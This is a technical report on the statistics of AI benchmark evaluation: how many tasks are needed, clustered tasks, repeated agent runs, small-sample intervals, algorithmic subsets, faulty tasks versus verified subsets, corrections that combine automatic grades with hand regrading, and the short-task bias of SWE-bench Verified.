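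Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap. The example seems to set the variance of the per-question difference too high, at 1/9. Miller's stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which would lower the requirement to about 727. But even 1,000 is optimistic for agents, because the example assumes that a model's result on each question has no randomness. That is far from true of an agent that gets one attempt and either passes or fails. With *d* = 20%, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,740 tasks and detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,900, which is more than the full SWE-bench contains.

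Ranking many models at once requires still more tasks. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper introducing a statistics library for AI evaluations, corrected for this when reanalysing nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have separated some of these models.

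### Tasks that share a source

These formulas assume that each task adds independent information. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models twice, first treating all questions as independent and then clustering related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

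If each source contributes *m* tasks and results from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

Qiu tested this on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates school maths problems by filling in templates, and a model that solves one version of a template usually solves the others (ρ = 0.74). A set of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 Python projects, and the correlation within a project is only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects, rather than at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making them about as precise as 26 randomly drawn tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight projects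 was slightly more precise than a random draw.

Clustering among the 500 tasks doesn't matter for estimating how a model would do on more tasks from the same 12 projects, but it does matter for claims about Python projects in general, because the sample includes only 12 of them. With Qiu's correlation, the standard error for such a claim would be at least 1.6 times as large, or more than three points instead of two. Clustering probably matters less for comparisons between models. When Qiu adjusted for how hard each task was, the correlation fell to 0.012, and a paired comparison also removes much of the effect of difficulty.

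Correcting for clusters is hard when a subset has very few of them. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, redraws whole sources at random and recalculates the score each time. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the subset covered two projects, and never when it covered one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimated those differences from other systems' results on the full set. Results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one.

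### Running each task more than once

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation, and one configuration still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model under test. In the new data, one model's average did fall from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero.

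Averaging over several runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between impossible and trivial, averaging two runs removes a third of a single score's variance, and averaging four removes half. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the limit appears to be lower for some agents. A configuration that averaged 63.5% had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points, so only about a quarter of the variance came from run-to-run variation. For a weaker configuration, which averaged 23.9%, the share was about half.

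Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, where pairing has already removed much of the error from the choice of tasks. Wang found that run-to-run variation usually makes up most of the remaining error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the gap between two typical models that each solve about half must be 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to eight points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between two and four. In a similar example from Miller with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, ten runs per model reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

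For a fixed number of attempts, trying new tasks is better than repeating old ones. One attempt at each of a hundred tasks reduces both the error from the choice of tasks and the error from random variation between attempts, while ten attempts at each of ten tasks reduce only the second. Repeats make sense once every task has been used, which happens soon with a small verified subset.

Repeated runs are expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs and a one-point improvement about 36. At the June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 per run, nine runs would cost between $6,400 and $8,400 for each agent. These run counts are consistent with a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.5 points, if variation from the choice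 of tasks is ignored. Nine runs can therefore show that an agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

### Intervals for small sets

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few tasks, this approximation can be badly wrong. A model that solves all 50 tasks in a set gets a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certain to be 100%. A model that solves 47 gets an interval from 87.4% to 100.6%.

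In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem on small evaluations. They tested several kinds of interval on simulated results where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval, which relies on the theorem, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws tasks from the results at random, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

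Two simple alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed score, using a standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of from the score. For a score of 47 out of 50, it runs from 83.8% to 97.9%. The Bayesian alternative treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand and updates on the results. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the true rate follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For a model that solves all 50 tasks, both methods give an interval of about 93% to 100%.

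Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets, so nobody needs to decide how large is large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 50 pass-or-fail items, a standard interval (the t-interval) contained the true rate in 87.8% of its overall tests, against 95.2% for Wilson. On data from real evaluations, the figures were much closer, at 93.7% and 95.8%. The choice matters for sets of 50 and for scores near 0% or 100%, but hardly at all for a score of 70% on 500 tasks, where the standard interval runs from 66.0% to 74.0% and Wilson's from 65.8% to 73.9%.

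The exact version of McNemar's test compares two models on a small set without relying on a bell-curve approximation. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account, because the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for paired comparisons missed the true difference far too often on small sets. Better intervals describe the uncertainty from a fifty-task set more accurately, but they do not reduce it.

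### Choosing tasks by algorithm

A carefully chosen subset may be more precise than a random one of the same size. Several algorithms use earlier models' results to pick a few tasks that represent the rest. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) is the most thorough test of this idea that this report covers. It measures how often such subsets rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark.

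The study covered four benchmarks of mainly multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. It used existing results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the others. In each of 50 trials, Yauney and colleagues randomly divided the models into two groups. The algorithms selected tasks using results from the first group, usually 300 models, and the researchers tested the selection on the second group. Subsets ranged from 10 to 1,000 questions, or up to 200 for GPQA.

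They compared four algorithms with random selection. Anchor Points groups questions on which earlier models show similar patterns of confidence, then keeps one question from each group. The tinyBenchmarks method does something similar using item response theory, a statistical model from exam design that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. Of the other two, one selects questions across a range of confidence levels, and the other selects questions that are dissimilar to each other.

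For each size of gap between two models on the full benchmark, Yauney and colleagues calculated how often the subset ranked the better model first. Their main measure, the minimum detectable ability difference, is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than the minimum detectable difference in the table above, because the better model only has to score higher. It requires a gap of roughly 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.8, so a value of two points does not mean that a two-point gap would be statistically significant.

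Even by this lenient measure, ten questions were not enough to reliably order two models with close scores. The best method, usually Anchor Points, needed a gap of at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. With ten MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random selection needed 20.

The algorithms' advantage disappeared as the subsets grew. At about 250 questions, or 200 for GPQA, random selection did about as well, and every method could rank models two points apart. At 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups had become too uneven, since 47% contained a single question and the largest tenth of the groups held half of all questions.

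Models of similar size are harder to separate because their scores are close together. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of pairs were at most five points apart. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least five points to rank two models reliably, so more than half of the pairs were too close. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of pairs were too close. The top model was easier to identify because it was well ahead of most others.

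These results may not fully apply to verified subsets, for two reasons. The study used older open models, none of which scored above 59% on MMLU-Pro, and stronger models may make different mistakes. It also tested the effect of a subset's size, not the effect of checking its tasks. Because it treated the full benchmark's ranking as correct, despite any faulty questions in the benchmark, it cannot show whether a small checked set would rank models better than the full one.

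Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, choose the subset more directly. Their algorithm starts with a random subset and swaps questions one at a time so that earlier models' scores on the subset match their full-benchmark scores as closely as possible. It had smaller errors than methods that group similar questions, but drawing many random subsets and keeping the best match also worked well. Li and Xiong found that a single random draw works well on average but sometimes poorly.

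### Small subsets for agents

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, so an unlucky random selection matters more. Ndzomga tested how well about 20 of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini reproduce the ranking from all 50, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Random subsets averaged 0.90 but ranged from 0.695 to 0.977. Keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved gave an average of 0.92 over several tests. The average gain is small, so the main benefit of this rule is protection against an unlucky selection. Comparing the 0.92 average with 0.695, the worst result from hundreds of random subsets, somewhat exaggerates that benefit.

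Reducing the number of tasks in this way preserved rankings much better than scores. Across eight benchmarks, Ndzomga used the chosen tasks to predict the full scores of agents whose results had not informed the selection. Even the best selection method for each benchmark explained only 54% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from reduced sets. A company that needs to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would have to run the full set.

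*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ranking with a different set of tasks. It compared 40 tasks chosen by a search algorithm, five for each of eight skills, with random subsets of the same size. Choosing the tasks reduced the error in the scores but added little to the accuracy of the ranking. Random subsets had a Kendall's τ (another rank correlation) of 0.88 with the full ranking, which means that about 94% of pairs were in the right order. Their scores had an average error of 3.7 points.

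A subset will look better than it is if its makers test it on the same agents whose results they used to choose its tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, avoided this by leaving out one agent at a time, choosing the tasks without its results, and comparing that agent's score on the subset with its score on the full set.

Small sets can produce high rank correlations even though they can reliably detect only large differences between agents. This is because a leaderboard usually includes some very weak and some very strong agents, and almost any subset will rank those correctly. Most of the mistakes will be among agents with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer or developer is choosing between.

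Adding tasks is not always enough to tell two models apart. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and some models work better in one scaffold than in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including SWE-bench Verified Mini. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in measured results that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves.

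Adding tasks makes a model ranking more reliable only up to a limit, because some models suit particular scaffolds better than others. Reliability cannot exceed *M*/(*M* + *S*/*a*), where *M* is the variance between models, *S* is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and *a* is the number of scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated that infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On one web-browsing benchmark that already had 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

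The SWE-bench Verified Mini data cover 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 model-scaffold pairs, so only two models were run in both scaffolds. Someone who wants to compare models rather than particular agents built from them would probably learn more by running the same 50 tasks in a second scaffold than by adding 50 tasks in the first.

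## Is a small clean set better than a large flawed one?

The full SWE-bench has 4.6 times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified. If every task were sound, the full set would measure the gap between two models about twice as precisely. But many of its tasks are faulty, and whether it still gives the better comparison depends on how those tasks affect the models' scores. A task that every model fails harms a comparison much less than one that a particular model tends to pass.

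### A simplified model of faulty tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 tasks, of which 1,400 are sound and 600 (30%) are faulty. Models A and B attempt each task once. The per-task difference is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 otherwise. On sound tasks, this difference has a variance of 0.2, which is typical of two models whose results differ on about a fifth of tasks. The alternative to using all 2,000 tasks is a verified subset of 500, drawn at random from the 1,400 sound ones. This simplified example assumes that tasks are independent, that all the faults are of one kind and, for now, that the people who checked the 500 made no mistakes.

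Suppose that no model can pass a faulty task. Both models then fail all 600, so these tasks add nothing to the comparison. A true lead of four points on sound tasks shrinks to 2.8 points on the full set, but the random error shrinks by the same factor, so the full set compares the models as well as its 1,400 sound tasks would on their own. The standard error of the lead on sound tasks is √(0.2/1,400), or 1.2 points, compared with √(0.2/500), or 2.0 points, for the verified subset. McNemar's test gives the same answer with or without the impossible tasks, because it ignores tasks on which both models get the same result. The same is true of tasks whose tests accept every answer, because both models pass them.

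In this case, checking corrects the absolute score but does not improve the comparison between models. A model that solves 70% of sound tasks scores 49% on the full set.

Now suppose instead that the grader passes or fails each model on a faulty task by an independent coin flip. Something close to this can happen when a task has several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, so that each model has to guess. The difference on such a task averages zero, but its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, more than twice that of a sound task. If A's true lead is δ, the differences over the whole set add up to 1,400δ on average, with a variance of 1,400 × 0.2 + 600 × 0.5 = 580. Dividing the sum by 1,400 gives an estimate of δ with variance 580/1,400². A clean set of *n* tasks would give a variance of 0.2/*n*, and the two are equal when

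*n* = 0.2 × 1,400²/580 ≈ 676.

The 2,000 tasks therefore give about the same precision as 676 sound ones. A verified subset of 500 is slightly less precise than the full set, with a standard error of 2.0 points against 1.7, while one of 700 would be slightly more precise. The subset size needed to match the full set depends on how often the random grader marks answers correct. If each model passes a faulty task only 10% of the time, the full set is as precise as about 1,010 sound tasks.

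Adding tasks does not correct the bias when the faults favour one model. Suppose that 30% of tasks are faulty and that B passes those tasks ten points more often than A. This shifts the result by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points in B's favour, whether the benchmark has 200 tasks or 20,000. If A leads by four points on sound tasks, its average lead on the full set is 0.7 × 4 − 3 = −0.2 points, which puts B slightly ahead. The full set tends to reverse any true lead for A of less than 4.3 points, and adding tasks makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A clean set needs about 110 tasks to bring its standard error down to the same 4.3 points.

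B could have such an advantage if it had seen the developers' fixes in training. It might then reproduce the exact warning that the scikit-learn test requires, which A could only guess. Whether a faulty task makes a comparison misleading therefore depends on which models are being compared.

### When the check itself makes mistakes

In practice, checking also discards some sound tasks and misses some faulty ones. The table uses the same invented error rates as the earlier SWE-bench calculation, which assumed that each annotator wrongly flags 20% of sound tasks and catches 60% of faulty ones. "Worth" means the number of sound tasks that would compare two models equally well.

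| Check | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Worth if faulty tasks are impossible | Worth if graded by coin flip | Shift if faults favour one model by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 600 | 1,400 | 676 | 3.0 points |
| One annotator | 1,120 | 240 | 1,120 | 729 | 1.8 points |
| Majority of three | 1,254 | 211 | 1,254 | 883 | 1.4 points |
| Worst label of three | 717 | 38 | 717 | 632 | 0.5 points |
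| Perfect check, 500 tasks | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The worst-label rule, which OpenAI used, gives a less precise comparison between models than no check at all, even when faulty tasks are graded by coin flip. It removes nearly all the random grading but also discards half of the sound tasks. A majority vote gives a more precise comparison in this case. The worst-label rule is best when faults favour one model and when measuring the absolute score, so it suited OpenAI, which needed that score. If the faulty tasks are impossible, a model that solves 70% of sound tasks would score 66% after the worst-label check and 60% after a majority vote.

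### One label for each item, or several?

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024, revised April 2026) proves a related theorem about benchmarks whose answer keys may contain errors. It considers the comparison of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. The benchmark maker can collect a fixed number of labels, each of which may be wrong. The maker can collect one label for each of many items, or several labels for each of fewer items and use the majority label. If the total number of labels is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier.

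For example, suppose that two classifiers are right on 75% and 85% of items, that each label is right 80% of the time, and that all these errors are independent. When the classifiers disagree, a wrong label credits the wrong one, so the expected gap shrinks from ten points to (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 10 = 6 points. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected gap to 7.9 points. With 1,500 items labeled once each, the gap has a standard error of 1.46 points and is 4.1 standard errors from zero. With 500 items labeled three times each, the standard error is 2.52 points, and the larger gap is only 3.1 standard errors from zero.

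Other label accuracies give the same result. Three votes per item widen the measured gap by at most a factor of 1.5, while three times as many items cut the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt turn this rough comparison into a proof using Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of a wrong ranking falls as the set grows. The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. For smaller ones, they calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exceptions other than apparent rounding errors.

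The theorem requires each label to be more likely right than wrong, and labels for the same item to be independent. Labels must be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This condition could fail if the worse classifier was trained on part of the test set, including its label errors. Label accuracy also must not vary much more among the items that only the worse classifier gets right than among those that only the better one gets right.

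Dorner and Hardt name three exceptions to their advice. Several labels per item may be better if a classifier's exact error rate matters more than its rank, if unlabelled items are expensive, or if there is good reason to think the conditions fail. They also recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start, to check whether the instructions are ambiguous. It is still not known whether the result extends to more than two classes.

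### Does the theorem apply to agent benchmarks?

The exception for expensive items matters a great deal for agents, because someone has to run every model on every task. Let *c* be the price of a label and *r* the total cost of running all the models on one item. For a fixed budget, precision depends on the square of the factor by which labels shrink the gap, divided by the cost per item. If labels are right 80% of the time, this is 0.6²/(*c* + *r*) for one label per item and 0.792²/(3*c* + *r*) for three. Three labels per item give more precision once *r* is more than about 1.7 times *c*.

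A review for SWE-bench Verified took about 27 minutes, or $22.50 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Running one task cost between $1.43 and $1.87 at June 2026 prices. By this rough calculation, three reviews per task become the better choice after 20 to 27 runs of the benchmark. Qiu's analysis alone used SWE-bench Verified results from 129 systems. However, a benchmark's creators usually pay for the checking and its users pay for the runs, so creators who consider only their own costs will check too little.

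Broken tests also differ from noisy labels because they give the same wrong verdict every time they are run. Dorner and Hardt point out that voting brings no benefit if each item's label is either always right or always wrong. Broken tests also fall outside the theorem, which requires every label to be more likely right than wrong.

Broken tests do less harm than wrong binary labels in one respect: neither model gets credit on an impossible task, while a wrong label credits the classifier that answered incorrectly. If 30% of binary labels are wrong at random, the expected gap between two classifiers shrinks by 60%, and 2,000 items are only as informative as about 320 clean ones. If 30% of agent tasks are impossible, the gap shrinks by 30%, and 2,000 tasks are as informative as 1,400 clean ones.

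A person who reads the task and its tests can find a fault that no number of reruns would reveal, so this kind of check adds more than another noisy label would. If the check were always right, it would be worth paying up to 1/(2*q* − 1)² times the price of a label that is right with probability *q*, which is 2.8 times the price at 80% accuracy and 6.25 times at 70%. The theorem is therefore a good argument against buying repeated labels of the same quality, but not against verification.

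### Correcting the full set with a regraded sample

Benchmark users can combine the full set with careful grading. They can run the full set with its imperfect grader, have people regrade a random sample of the model's answers, and use the errors found there to correct the full score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this method, in which the initial grades can come from any machine-learning system. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in survey statistics.

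Let *n* be the number of regraded tasks and *N* the number of other tasks. Then

corrected score = average automatic grade on the *N* tasks + average of (hand grade − automatic grade) on the *n* tasks,

standard error = √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*),

where *V*₁ is the variance of the difference between hand and automatic grades, and *V*₂ is the variance of the automatic grades. The correction removes the grader's average error, however large it is. A poor grader makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

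Suppose a model attempts the 2,000 tasks from the earlier example, in which the tests reject every solution to the 600 faulty ones. People regrade 200 randomly chosen answers by hand. They accept 136 (68%), while the tests accepted only 94 of the same answers (47%), so the correction is 21 points. Adding this to the model's automatic score of 49% on the other 1,800 tasks gives a corrected score of 70%. Its standard error is 3.1 points, barely smaller than the 3.3 points from using the 200 hand grades alone.

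*PPI++ (2023)* improves on this by giving the automatic grades less weight when they are less informative. The estimate becomes

hand score on the *n* tasks + λ × (automatic score on the *N* tasks − automatic score on the *n* tasks).

The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the regraded tasks and the rest. In the example, the automatic score was two points lower on the regraded tasks than on the rest, which suggests they were slightly harder than average. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the automatic grades. The best value of λ is the covariance of the hand and automatic grades divided by the product of (1 + *n*/*N*) and the variance of the automatic grades. Here it is about 0.54, which gives a score of 69.1% with a standard error of 2.6 points. This estimate, based on 200 regraded answers, is about as precise as one from 320 hand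 grades used alone.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents at work that experts have labelled safe or risky. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled about 65.5% of the records risky, while the experts labelled 52.5% risky. The researchers hid all but 100 expert labels, estimated the share of risky records, and repeated this 1,000 times with different samples. Combining the 100 labels with the judge's verdicts gave estimates as precise as those from 143 expert labels alone, or 157 when the method treated the five application areas separately. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts were less than half as wide as those from the 100 expert labels, but almost always missed the true share.

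*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference (2026)* gives the rule of thumb that the number of hand grades needed falls by roughly the share of their variation that the automatic grades explain. If the automatic grades explain half the variation, about half as many hand grades are needed. The paper's formulas become unreliable below about 20 hand grades, and Martinon and colleagues advise at least 50 for the standard intervals.

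Regrading makes grading more accurate but does not make tasks clearer, a limit the formulas do not show. If a task is so vague that nobody can say what a correct answer would be, a person reading the model's answer cannot determine the right grade.

### Correcting a comparison

To compare two models, the evaluator regrades by hand both models' answers to the same random tasks and applies the correction to the difference between their scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) develops this version and validates it on six machine-translation datasets. It shows that if the regraded part is small, the share of hand grades saved is about the squared correlation between the hand-graded and automatic differences, so a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40%. Even an automatic grader that tends to favour the worse translation can save work, because the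 correction accounts for the direction of the correlation.

In the simplified model, assume that the hand-graded difference also has a variance of 0.2 on faulty tasks. If those tasks are impossible, the squared correlation is 0.7, and regrading 200 tasks for both models gives the precision of about 540 clean tasks. With coin-flip grading, the figures are 0.34 and about 290. The uncorrected full set is much more precise, equivalent to 1,400 and 676 clean tasks in the two cases, because it relies on the assumption that the faults favour neither model. The correction does not need that assumption, so the 400 extra gradings are worthwhile mainly when someone suspects that the faults do favour one model.

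### Why a verified subset cannot supply the correction

An existing verified subset can't serve as the regraded part, because the correction depends on how often the grader is wrong across the full set, and the check has removed the tasks on which it is wrong. In the example, hand grades and test results would agree on every verified task, so the average difference would be zero and the "corrected" score would stay at 49%. The basic method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues assumes that the regraded and remaining items come from the same distribution, and a filtered subset violates that assumption by design.

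The check can still help decide which answers to regrade. If it correctly sorted the tasks into 1,400 sound and 600 faulty ones, the automatic scores on the sound tasks need no correction, and all 200 regradings can go to the faulty ones. The overall score is then 0.7 times the automatic score on the sound tasks plus 0.3 times the hand score on the faulty ones. Its standard error is √(0.7² × 0.21/1,400 + 0.3² × 0.21/200), or 1.3 points, half that of purely random regrading.

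Since no check is perfect, evaluators should also regrade some tasks that passed, to measure the grader's error on them. They could use OpenAI's published annotations this way for SWE-bench, because the annotations cover a random sample of the full set, including the rejected tasks.

### The limit on savings

A poor automatic grader limits how much any statistical method can gain from its grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for pass-or-fail grades, when a randomly chosen part is regraded by hand. They show that no unbiased method can give an estimate more precise than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many hand grades would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between hand and automatic grades. The limit holds however many automatic grades are available.

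They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. Automatic grades can then make the hand grades worth at most twice as many. If the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit is 2/ε, where ε is the grader's error rate divided by the model's. For example, if the model fails 30% of tasks and the grader misjudges 5% of its answers, ε is 1/6 and the limit is 12.

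The savings in hand grading tend to shrink as models improve. In the example with 600 impossible tasks, ρ² is about 0.41 for a model that truly solves 70%, so a set of hand grades gives at most the precision of a set 1.7 times as large. For a model that truly solves 90%, the tests misgrade 27% of its answers, though only 10% of its answers are wrong. The factor falls to about 1.2, and regrading 200 answers gives at most the precision of 247 hand grades.

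Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model grader could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. The reduction stayed below a factor of two unless leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When graders gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, it rose slightly above two for one stronger model. High agreement with the truth does not guarantee a large reduction, because a grader can agree almost all the time and still have no correlation with the truth. If a model is right 99% of the time, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the truth on 99% of them but does not help to find the errors.

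The proofs apply to any biased grader, including poorly instructed human workers and software tests. The twofold limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as is often the case with good software tests. Dorner and colleagues say that dividing the tasks into groups before sampling, as in the example with 1,400 sound and 600 faulty tasks, might save more, but in their experiments at the frontier it rarely saved more than a factor of two.

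### Dividing a budget between running and checking

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of answers to regrade when both kinds of grade cost money. Let *E* be the average squared error of the automatic grade, which for pass-or-fail tasks is the share of answers on which it is wrong, and let *V* be the variance of the hand grades. The best share is

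√((cost of running and automatic grading/cost of regrading) × *E*/(*V* − *E*)),

unless this is 1 or more, or *E* is at least as large as *V*. In those cases it is best to regrade everything.

Suppose that only 10% of tasks are impossible and the model truly solves 70%, so that *E* is 0.07 and *V* is 0.21. If running a task costs $1.65 and regrading an answer costs $22.50, it is best to regrade 19% of the answers. A budget of $5,000 then pays for about 840 runs and 160 regradings, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Regrading every answer would limit the same budget to 207 tasks and raise the standard error to 3.2 points. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, *E* equals *V*, and under the formula it is best to regrade every answer. The formula slightly understates the value of automatic grades because it gives them full weight, while PPI++ could still get some use out of them with a smaller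 λ.

Regrading has to be repeated for every new model, while one check of the tasks is enough for all later models. If regrading an answer takes as long as reviewing a task did for SWE-bench Verified, regrading 200 answers takes 90 hours per model. The original check took an estimated 2,265 hours, about as long as regrading 200 answers from each of 25 models. A company that tests a few models on its own benchmark would probably do better to regrade a sample of their answers, whereas a public benchmark that hundreds of teams will run justifies a full check of its tasks.

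## What does a verified subset leave out?

The check that produced SWE-bench Verified removed long tasks far more often than short ones, and it deliberately removed vague requests. Its 500 tasks are therefore not a random sample of all the sound ones, although the earlier comparison between a clean subset and a flawed full set treated the checked tasks that way. Both kinds of removal affect what a score on the 500 tasks means.

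### The shift towards short tasks

OpenAI's annotators estimated that 77.8% of the 1,699 tasks they reviewed would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In SWE-bench Verified, the share is 91%. About 377 of the reviewed tasks were estimated to take longer, and only 45 of them (12%) were included, compared with roughly 37% of the shorter tasks. The final draw didn't cause this difference, because OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could.

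Long tasks may be faulty more often, since a large change involves more decisions that hidden tests can depend on. Annotators may also be more likely to wrongly flag a task when it is complicated. With the hypothetical error rates used earlier for three annotators, a 12% survival rate would mean that about one in eight long tasks was sound, compared with 69% of short tasks. If long tasks were sound as often as short ones, each annotator would have to wrongly flag nearly half of the sound long tasks, instead of one in five. Neither extreme seems likely, so both explanations are probably partly right.

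The shift raises scores even if a model's ability stays the same. A model that solves 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones would score:

- 0.91 × 80% + 0.09 × 30% = 75.5% on the verified mix
- 0.778 × 80% + 0.222 × 30% = 68.9% on the original mix

The second calculation is an example of reweighting, which multiplies each group's score by that group's share of the original set and adds the results. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, gives scores by estimated time for 88 models, so those scores can be reweighted.

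| Model | Short tasks solved (of 455) | Long tasks solved (of 45) | Published score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 444 | 41 | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 364 | 34 | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 376 | 22 | 79.6% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 372 | 19 | 78.2% | 73.0% |

Reweighting hardly changes the score of Claude Opus 5, which solves nearly every task. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have the same published score, but their reweighted scores differ by 3.9 points because Sonnet solved 12 more of the long tasks.

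Reweighted scores are less certain because the set has few long tasks. For the model that solves 80% of the shorter tasks and 30% of the long ones, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.1 points. The 45 long tasks are 9% of the set but contribute more than half of the reweighted score's variance. Without pairing, the gap between Sonnet and Gemini has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

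Reweighting also assumes that the 45 surviving tasks resemble other sound long tasks. They may be unusually tidy, since none of the three annotators objected to them. The time estimates are rough too. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, cites a small METR test in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks rated at under 15 minutes.

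### Was the subset merely easier?

The loss of long tasks explains little of GPT-4o's rise from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on the 500 verified tasks. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks, it would have solved 20.6% of the short ones to score 16% on the full set. At those rates, it would score 18.7% on the verified subset's mix of short and long tasks, which accounts for only 2.7 points of the 17.2-point rise. A shift among the short tasks towards those that take only a few minutes could explain some of the rest.

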